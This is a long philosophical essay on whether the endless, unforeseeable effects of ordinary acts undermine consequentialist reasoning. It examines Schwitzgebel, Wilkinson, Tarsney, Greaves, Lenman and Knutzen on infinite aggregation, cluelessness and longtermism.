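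There are two better objections to the proposal. First, if a scientist would have lived but for one photon, her whole life depended on that photon, however many other causes her death also needed. Second, in space that isn't expanding, the number of later events an act can affect grows as fast as the number of other causes of each event, so the act's smaller share in each event is offset by its share in more events, and the total does not converge.

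### A lead of 100

Suppose the gift is initially 100 units better than the fire, and each later difference between the two outcomes is random and independent of the others, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After N such differences, the gift's lead is 100 plus a random amount whose typical size is √N.

| Later differences counted | Typical size of the random part | Chance that the gift is ahead | Gift's expected lead |
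|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 84% | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 54% | 100 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 50.04% | 100 |

The running total is a random walk that crosses zero infinitely many times, so the gift never stays ahead for good, and there is no final total. But the gift's expected lead is exactly 100 at every stage. A theory that ranks actions by which outcome will actually be better therefore can't rank them in this example, while one that compares expectations at each stage always favours the gift.

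### Comparing outcomes

Wilkinson's method of expanded addition compares two outcomes by drawing larger and larger spheres around a point in space and time and adding up how much more value the first outcome has than the second inside each sphere. The first outcome is better if, for every starting point, this sum eventually becomes positive and stays positive.

The method's rankings depend on position, which may seem morally odd. Wilkinson defends this by imagining an infinitely long line of people in which either every second or every fifth person will be killed. Both options kill infinitely many people, but killing every second person seems clearly worse. Expanded addition also ranks it as worse, because the deaths are closer together along the line. Wilkinson argues that a method cannot rank the two options if it ignores position but still counts an outcome as better when it is better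 for everyone.

The case closest to Schwitzgebel's is "Writing or Netflix". Rita can spend an hour finishing a paper on ethics or watching television. If she finishes the paper, a policymaker will read it and increase aid funding, which will save k people from painful deaths. Either choice also changes whom other people meet and when they conceive children, so random differences between the outcomes continue forever. The running total is again a random walk. However large k is, the total keeps returning to zero, so neither outcome stays ahead.

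Wilkinson therefore proposes a stronger rule, which adds up the area between the two running totals, so a long or large lead counts for more than a brief or small one. He says that in Rita's case this area will certainly go to plus or minus infinity, with an even chance of each, so one outcome is definitely better, but nobody can know which. Schwitzgebel accepts this description and concludes that the rule gives no reason to choose the charity over the fire.

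The mathematics supports a weaker claim than either of them makes. Wilkinson relies on the fact that the chance of finding the area between any two fixed bounds falls towards zero. This means the area becomes very large, but it could still keep switching between positive and negative. Vysotsky (2011), in *Positivity of integrated random walks*, recounts Yakov Sinai's result that, for the simplest random walk, the chance that the area stays positive for N steps falls roughly as N^(−1/4). *Sinaĭ excursions* (2024) notes that Vysotsky extended this to a wide class of walks. Staying positive for sixteen times as long is therefore about half as likely, and the chance of staying positive forever is zero.

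Starting with a lead of 100 does not change this. The lead adds 100N to the area after N steps, but the random part is typically about 0.58 × N^(3/2), which eventually becomes much larger. After ten billion steps, the chance that the area favours the gift is about 50.07 per cent. The area keeps swinging between ever larger positive and negative values, so Wilkinson's rule does not rank Rita's outcomes.

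This is also a problem for the way Wilkinson (2020) handles risk in *Infinite aggregation and risk*. The method first measures how much better or worse each possible outcome is than some baseline, then weights these differences by their probabilities. It therefore works only if the outcomes can already be compared, which endless random effects may prevent.

Expanded addition also assumes fixed distances in space and time, but in relativity, observers who move relative to one another measure these distances differently. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* addresses this problem.

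### Comparing probabilities place by place

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, set out a principle that does not need to know which outcome will be better. It considers each "location", which may be a person or a position in space and time, and each value v that the location might have. For the gift and the fire, it adds up

v × (probability of v at that location given the gift − probability of v there given the fire)

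over all locations and values. If the sum is positive in whatever order one adds the terms, the gift is better.

Tarsney and Wilkinson apply this to the far future that Schwitzgebel describes. What we do now may determine which Boltzmann brains form after heat death, and what they experience. But our evidence gives no reason to think that any particular event in that future is more probable after one act than after another. The terms for those events are therefore all zero, and the sum in the example is 100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + …, or 100. This also removes the small-credence problem, because multiplying zero by any credence in the cosmology still gives zero.

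Schwitzgebel considers a similar move, treating all the later terms as equal in expectation and subtracting them from both sides. He rejects it because applying ordinary algebra to infinite series leads to absurdities. One is Hilbert's Hotel, which is full but can always take another guest if everyone moves up one room. Another is the "proof" that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. He adds that mathematicians evaluate such series by their limits instead.

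But these absurdities come from moving terms or from treating a sum without a limit as an ordinary number. In the hotel, every guest changes rooms, and the usual derivation of −1/12 shifts a copy of a series by one place before adding it. A method that compares the same locations in a fixed order does neither. It subtracts at each location and then adds the differences. In the example, the running sum is 100 at every step, so its limit is 100 by the standard Schwitzgebel recommends, and his ban does not apply to this method.

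This example doesn't even need a fixed order, since 100 and a series of zeros add up to 100 in any order. Order can matter when infinitely many differences are not zero. Lee's *A Puzzle about Sums* discusses the theorem that an infinite series can have different sums in different orders. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to about 0.69, but taking two positive terms for every negative one gives about 1.04. Anyone who fixes an order in such cases has to explain why that order is the right one. Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid the question by ranking options only when the order makes no difference.

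Equal expected values at each location are also not enough for their principle to rank two acts. Suppose one act gives every later location a value of 1 for certain, and another gives each an even chance of 0 or 2. The expected values match but the probabilities differ, so each location contributes one term of +1 and one of −1. The total then depends on the order in which the terms are added, and the principle gives no ranking. A method that first calculates the expected value at each location would rank the acts as equal.

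Schwitzgebel is still right that 100 is not the difference between two total expected values, because those totals don't exist. Ranking the gift first therefore requires a new rule, which is well justified because it agrees with the ordinary calculation at every finite stage.

### Schwitzgebel's two doubts

Schwitzgebel doubts that Tarsney and Wilkinson's method fully succeeds, partly because some locations may have infinite or undefined values, and subtracting infinity from infinity does not give zero. However, the method subtracts probabilities before multiplying them by values. Suppose a location has a 1/2 chance of having a value of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, but if these chances are the same under both acts, every term is still zero. The doubt remains for locations that could have infinite value or to which no probabilities can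 be assigned. Wilkinson argues that, on most plausible accounts of value, a finite region can hold only a finite amount of it.

Ignoring effects after heat death might not guarantee a defined expected value either. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports a spread of probabilities for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. That would also be a problem for Schwitzgebel's remedy, which relies on the remaining consequences having finite expected values.

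Schwitzgebel's more serious doubt is that some choices might change the expected value of infinitely many locations, as when somebody sends light signals towards galactic north instead of south. If expected value rose at infinitely many northern locations and fell at infinitely many southern ones, the total would depend on the order in which the changes were added. The example is weak, because light stretches as space expands and may have no lasting effect. A signal would also have to make later events predictably better or worse to change their expected value.

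Tarsney and Wilkinson describe more plausible cases. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run computers that simulate infinitely many minds. Their principle ranks an act as better if it raises the chance of an infinite population of happy people from 50 to 51 per cent. But it cannot rank the act if the population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Even a tiny credence in such a future brings back the difficulty that the zeros had removed. This problem might affect a very large gift to charity, but not a choice of breakfast that has no bearing on humanity's survival.

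### When everyone's prospects mislead

Other methods also compare worlds location by location. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, compares expected values by matching parts of one possible world with their counterparts in another. Schwitzgebel replies with an objection from the philosopher Christopher Meacham that such a method may rank a world in which everyone stays at home above one in which everyone flies apart, even if everyone is equally happy in both. Schwitzgebel doubts that Meacham's more cautious alternative fits a realistic infinite universe, because it requires comparisons to stay the same when locations are rearranged.

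Wilkinson has a different objection to the method shared by Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham, which compares the expected value at each location. In Wilkinson's example, a new energy source brings a large but temporary benefit at an unknown time, followed by pollution that fades but never ends. The numbers can be chosen so that every location gains on average, and the method therefore recommends the energy source, even though every possible outcome is infinitely worse than doing without it.

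*Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) shows that the conflict is not limited to expected values. In one example, hotel guests form two teams, each divided into groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on. In the first game, one coin flip picks the winning team, and a second coin is flipped until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, everyone in the winning team's nth group gets a cake. In the second game, everyone in the previous group of both teams gets a cake instead, or nobody does if n is 1.

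Every guest has the same chance of a cake in both games, but the guests together always get more cakes in the first: 2 instead of none, 16 instead of 4, 512 instead of 32, and so on. Hong and Russell prove that, under very weak assumptions, no theory can always favor options that give each person better prospects and also always favor options that are sure to turn out better overall.

Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle is not neutral in this conflict, though they present it as neutral in conflicts of this kind. Each guest's chances are the same in both games, so the principle's terms are all zero and it ranks the games as equally good. That is a real drawback of cancelling equal probabilities across infinitely many people. It does not undermine the ranking of the gift above the fire, because neither of those acts is sure to turn out better than the other.

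## Should effects nobody can foresee guide what we do?

The gift to charity ranks above the fire only if we are equally ignorant of the distant effects of each. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of ignorance well before Schwitzgebel and Barandes, because the same problem arises on Earth within a few generations. A note in *The Weirdness of the World* cites James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) for a finite version of the problem.

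Lenman starts from actions that affect which people come into existence. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, so everything the resulting child does depends on whether that person stopped to help.

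MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* summarizes Lenman's argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If we can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's consequences, consequentialism implies that we can hardly ever tell whether the act was right. We couldn't tell even whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust, because it changed who came into existence on an enormous scale. But we know that he was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

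One reply in the same notes is that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so unknown effects do not weaken the reason to save it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, adds that we have to settle what matters before asking whether we can reliably track it. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that we can know certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, even if we don't know most consequences of a single act.

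### When ignorance cancels out

Greaves accepts much of what Lenman says about actual outcomes. The number of people whose existence depends on a small delay grows with each generation, contrary to G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that an action's effects die away like ripples on a pond. Random good and bad effects are also unlikely to actually cancel out. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

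Moving your hand to the left might disturb the air and eventually set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, then a political uprising, then democratic reforms. It is equally plausible that keeping your hand still would lead to all of this. Greaves argues that you should give the two possibilities equal probability, in which case they add nothing to the difference in expected value between moving your hand and keeping it still.

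This reasoning relies on some version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that a principle can fail in general and still hold in some cases. Doctors depend on something like it when they interpret a medical trial starting from an "uninformative" prior probability. The principle applies particularly clearly to the two hand stories because they match in every detail.

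Unforeseen effects do not cancel out when there are different kinds of reasons on each side. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out insecticide-treated bednets, and the standard estimate of the benefit counts only the deaths prevented among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated rest on different kinds of reasons from the arguments that it is underpopulated, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

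Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness and tentatively suggests that a rational person in this position might hold a set of probability assignments instead of one. Some will favour the donation and others will not. A liberal rule would then permit both giving and not giving. A stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative does better on any assignment in the set, would permit neither. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

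Most effects after heat death are like those in the example of the hand and the hurricane. For every story in which the ripple from a raised hand saves a scientist, there is a matching one in which the ripple from a hand at rest does. Schwitzgebel and Barandes acknowledge in a note that the effects might be "symmetrical and canceling". The main exception is anything our descendants might do on purpose. Schwitzgebel thinks we should give some tiny credence to their surviving heat death by finding new sources of energy, and the arguments about whether their survival would be good do not come in matching pairs.

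### A billion years ahead

If effects after heat death are sheer chance, the obvious policy is to ignore them. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, published in the journal Utilitas, Schwitzgebel calls this reasonable but a large concession for longtermists. Anyone who ignores effects after heat death because nobody can foresee them should also ignore earlier effects that nobody can foresee. Schwitzgebel thinks effects become unforeseeable within a billion years, trillions of years before the last stars burn out.

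To show how little we know about that future, Schwitzgebel makes up arguments for policies he does not endorse. In one, a nuclear war today has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but it frightens any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 per cent per century to 1.9 per cent. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 14.0 per cent with the war and 13.3 per cent without it. If the survivors reduced the risk only to 1.95 per cent, the war's advantage would disappear. Nobody can estimate such a figure to within a twentieth of a percentage point, and he thinks longtermists' own forecasts have no better basis.

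He needs the arguments to balance exactly, because with trillions of lives at stake, odds of 50.1 to 49.9 would be enough to decide the matter. So he suggests either treating a war as exactly as likely to improve the billion-year future by any given amount as to worsen it by that amount, or concluding that mathematical decision theory fails here. Exactly even odds are hard to justify, since the arguments about nuclear war are not symmetrical. This looks like complex cluelessness, which gives us more reason to distrust the calculation than to use a probability of one half in it.

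In another version of the argument, we can tell which actions would help, but their chance of making a difference after a billion years is negligible. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance each century that something undoes the intended benefit or makes it redundant. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance that the benefit survives is (1/2)^10,000,000, which is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. The action's random effects may continue, but they are as likely to do harm as good.

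The best answer to this is that some events have lasting effects. Drake Thomas, commenting on the blog version, *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2022), wrote that a thriving civilisation is very hard to predict a billion years ahead, "but a dead one is very easy". Avoiding extinction also lets later people, who will know more, choose what to do next. Schwitzgebel replied that our survival might prevent a better and more durable species from existing. That reply concerns only whether the lasting effect is good. In the Utilitas paper he concedes that if we could obliterate the whole planet, it would be reasonable to expect a much worse future over the next billion years.

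However, preventing extinction now has a lasting benefit only if humanity also survives later threats. In an earlier post, Schwitzgebel argued that humanity could not survive for a million years with a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, and its chance of doing so would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) finds this and the post's three other objections unpersuasive. That calculation holds only if the risk never falls, and many longtermists think it will fall sharply if we get through the next few dangerous centuries.

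Schwitzgebel tests this possibility with figures he considers generous. He supposes that anyone who survives the next 10,000 years has a 1 per cent chance of reducing the risk to 1 per cent per million years. The chance of lasting a billion years is then about four in ten million. He concludes that the expected benefit is still negligible, but his figures do not quite support that.

On the same assumptions, a civilisation that reached the billion-year mark would last another 100 million years on average. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives. An action that reduced the risk of extinction now by one in a billion would add about four lives to the expected total from that period alone. With a 50 per cent chance of failure every century, the same action would add practically nothing. So the negligibility argument depends almost entirely on whether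 the risk can fall to such a low level and stay there.

The dispute makes little difference to what Schwitzgebel recommends. He supports most of the longtermists' practical proposals, such as preparing for pandemics and avoiding nuclear war, because they would help people over the next several centuries.

### Murder and cupcakes

A commenter on *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* concluded that if each event causes everything in the long run, then for a consequentialist, murdering someone is no worse than giving them a cupcake. The philosopher Quentin Smith had argued for a similar view in 2003. In *Every History*, Jonathan Knutzen summarises it as the claim that if the future is infinite, and certain other assumptions hold, it does not matter what we do. This form of nihilism is contingent because it depends on what the universe is like.

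Schwitzgebel answers that we obviously should not murder people for fun, so the mistake must be judging actions by all their consequences, however distant. Knutzen responds to nihilism in much the same way, arguing that we can be far more confident that we have reason to help people in need than that every step of an argument for nihilism is correct. He also considers several of Smith's assumptions implausible.

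The cupcake conclusion doesn't follow from the cosmology. If the total value of each act is undefined, the totals don't support "no worse than" any more than "worse than". If we compare the acts place by place, the only expected differences are a dead person on one side and a cupcake on the other. Another commenter was writing a novel in which an astrophysicist loses the will to live because nothing can add to an infinite total. The hero cures him by explaining surreal numbers, in which, as in the hyperreal numbers, a finite gain makes an infinite total larger.

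### Changing everything and changing nothing

Reviewers liked *The Weirdness of the World*, which Edouard Machery, in Science, called "brilliant, thought-provoking, and very enjoyable", and Carroll interviewed Schwitzgebel about it on the podcast Mindscape. But the argument about endless effects appears to have received few published replies. Knutzen's paper is the most relevant, although it discusses Schwitzgebel and Barandes only in its notes and defends a nearly opposite claim.

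Knutzen argues that an infinite universe contains every physically possible finite history, and that nothing we do affects which histories occur. Suppose you can help somebody called Ayumi. If you do, some of your duplicates in other regions still won't help their own Ayumis. If your duplicates help two-thirds of the time, that proportion comes from the laws of physics, and your choice doesn't change it. You make a difference to Ayumi but not, Knutzen says, to the moral quality of the world as a whole. The argument works even if only 95 per cent of possible histories occur, since you still couldn't change the pattern.

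Knutzen also finds it "hard to believe" that our actions have endless effects if the universe is heading for heat death. But his main claim is compatible with endless effects, because it is about the overall pattern of events, while Schwitzgebel and Barandes are talking about individual events. If somebody turned over every coin in an endless row that alternates between heads and tails, each coin would change, but the row would still alternate and still have infinitely many of each. In the same way, a raised hand could change who lives and who dies in infinitely many galaxies without changing what kinds of event occur or how often.

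The row is probably not all that matters. If you walk away from Ayumi, your duplicates don't help more often to make up for it. One person is worse off and nobody is better off, which is a good reason to call the outcome worse even though the proportions are the same. Knutzen accepts that a principle of this kind may correctly imply that you should help. But he objects that a strictly impersonal view, which gives no location special importance, cannot explain why you should care how things go in this history rather than another. However, a location can matter without mattering more than others, and this history is the only one in which you can help.

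Knutzen proposes limiting the duty to promote value to "around here", meaning our own history. A father who learns that he has infinitely many duplicates, some of whom ignore their crying daughters, still has every reason to comfort his own. This seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of endless effects. Knutzen allows "around here" to include the whole region we can affect, and he sets aside the possibility that our history has an infinite future. If Schwitzgebel and Barandes are right, that region contains infinitely many future galaxies, so the totals are infinite again. His rule would then also need a limit based on time or on what we can foresee.

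### Blame and the duty not to harm

Knutzen is more sympathetic to theories on which morality is about responding properly to people rather than producing the best total. Such theories avoid the infinite sums, but most include a strong duty not to harm others, and if Schwitzgebel and Barandes are right, raising your hand causes infinitely many deaths.

"Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything" calls it "bizarre" to think anyone deserves credit or blame for the distant deaths that moving a hand causes. You did not intend those deaths, and the inhabitants of those worlds would never list your hand among the causes worth putting in a history book. The point about intention does not cover the puppeteer, who means something to happen. A better reason is that nobody can avoid causing such deaths. As Schwitzgebel notes elsewhere, keeping your hand still would also cause infinitely many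 deaths, though different ones, and you can't tell which choice is worse.

The way people normally assign responsibility supports the same conclusion. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, we often treat a causal chain as broken when another person makes a voluntary choice or a coincidence intervenes. The story of the scientist and the telescope contains both. A consequentialist could use this to exclude distant effects, but according to the same notes, that may go against the spirit of consequentialism. Our reason to relieve a famine doesn't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

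Non-consequentialists face a further difficulty, which William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen call the paralysis argument. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, Schwitzgebel's kind of reasoning implies that we should do as little as possible. A commenter named Tyler raised this problem in reply to Schwitzgebel's 2021 post, and the chapter's notes cite the philosopher Howard Nye for a similar concern.

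Equal probabilities do not remove this problem. Suppose that causing a death counts twice as heavily as preventing one. If an unforeseeable effect of your action is equally likely to cause a death or prevent one, its expected score is

(1/2 × 1) − (1/2 × 2) = −1/2

Each further effect of this kind subtracts another half from the total, so if the effects never end, the total falls without limit. You could avoid this only by keeping still, and only if the deaths that follow count as deaths you allow rather than cause. In Schwitzgebel's broad sense of "cause", you cause those deaths too, so a strict ban on causing death would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

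Schwitzgebel replied to Tyler that "one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens", meaning that an absurd conclusion can be a reason to reject one of the premises. The most doubtful premise is that the duty not to harm covers deaths we can neither foresee nor make more likely. A duty not to expose people to extra risk would still forbid murder but would allow raising a hand.

### Preferring a universe that keeps our traces

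Schwitzgebel doesn't base decisions on endless effects, but he thinks it is reasonable to have feelings about them. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, he compares the Infinitary Cosmology with two alternatives. In the Small Cosmology, space is not much larger than what we can see, and everything ceases to exist after heat death. In the Erasure Cosmology, the universe continues forever but eventually loses every trace of us.

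Some people might prefer that their effects fade, like a walker's footprints. Schwitzgebel prefers to imagine that the footprints redirect the insects, which redirect the birds, until a thousand years later a robin sings differently in a willow. He finds no ethical reason to want this, since it does no predictable overall good, and no self-interested reason either. He even suggests that it might be admirably modest to hope one's effects stop. He prefers that they continue for aesthetic reasons, because he likes the thought of being tied to infinitely many later lives.

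Schwitzgebel does argue that an infinite universe is better than a finite one, but that argument is about the universe's size, not our influence on it. It assumes that large regions of the universe contain more good than bad, because they will almost certainly contain some flourishing lives. He answers the objection that endless repetition adds nothing by imagining a happy goldfish that swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes and forgets everything after thirty seconds. The goldfish would not want to stop merely because it had been round before, and stopping it would deprive it of something good. So further repetitions add value, though perhaps less than the first time.

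The goldfish already exists and wants to carry on, but nobody is disappointed if a galaxy never forms. So the example shows that repetition need not spoil a good life, but it doesn't show that a universe is better if it contains more good lives. Even if more good lives do make a universe better, an Erasure Cosmology with infinitely many flourishing galaxies would be just as good in this respect, though no trace of us would last.

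In the Hear This Idea interview, Schwitzgebel describes being part of an endless web of causes as "kind of cool", while the host reacts with horror. Neither can offer an argument to change the other's mind. Schwitzgebel also says that he would not be a consequentialist even if somebody solved the problems of infinite ethics.
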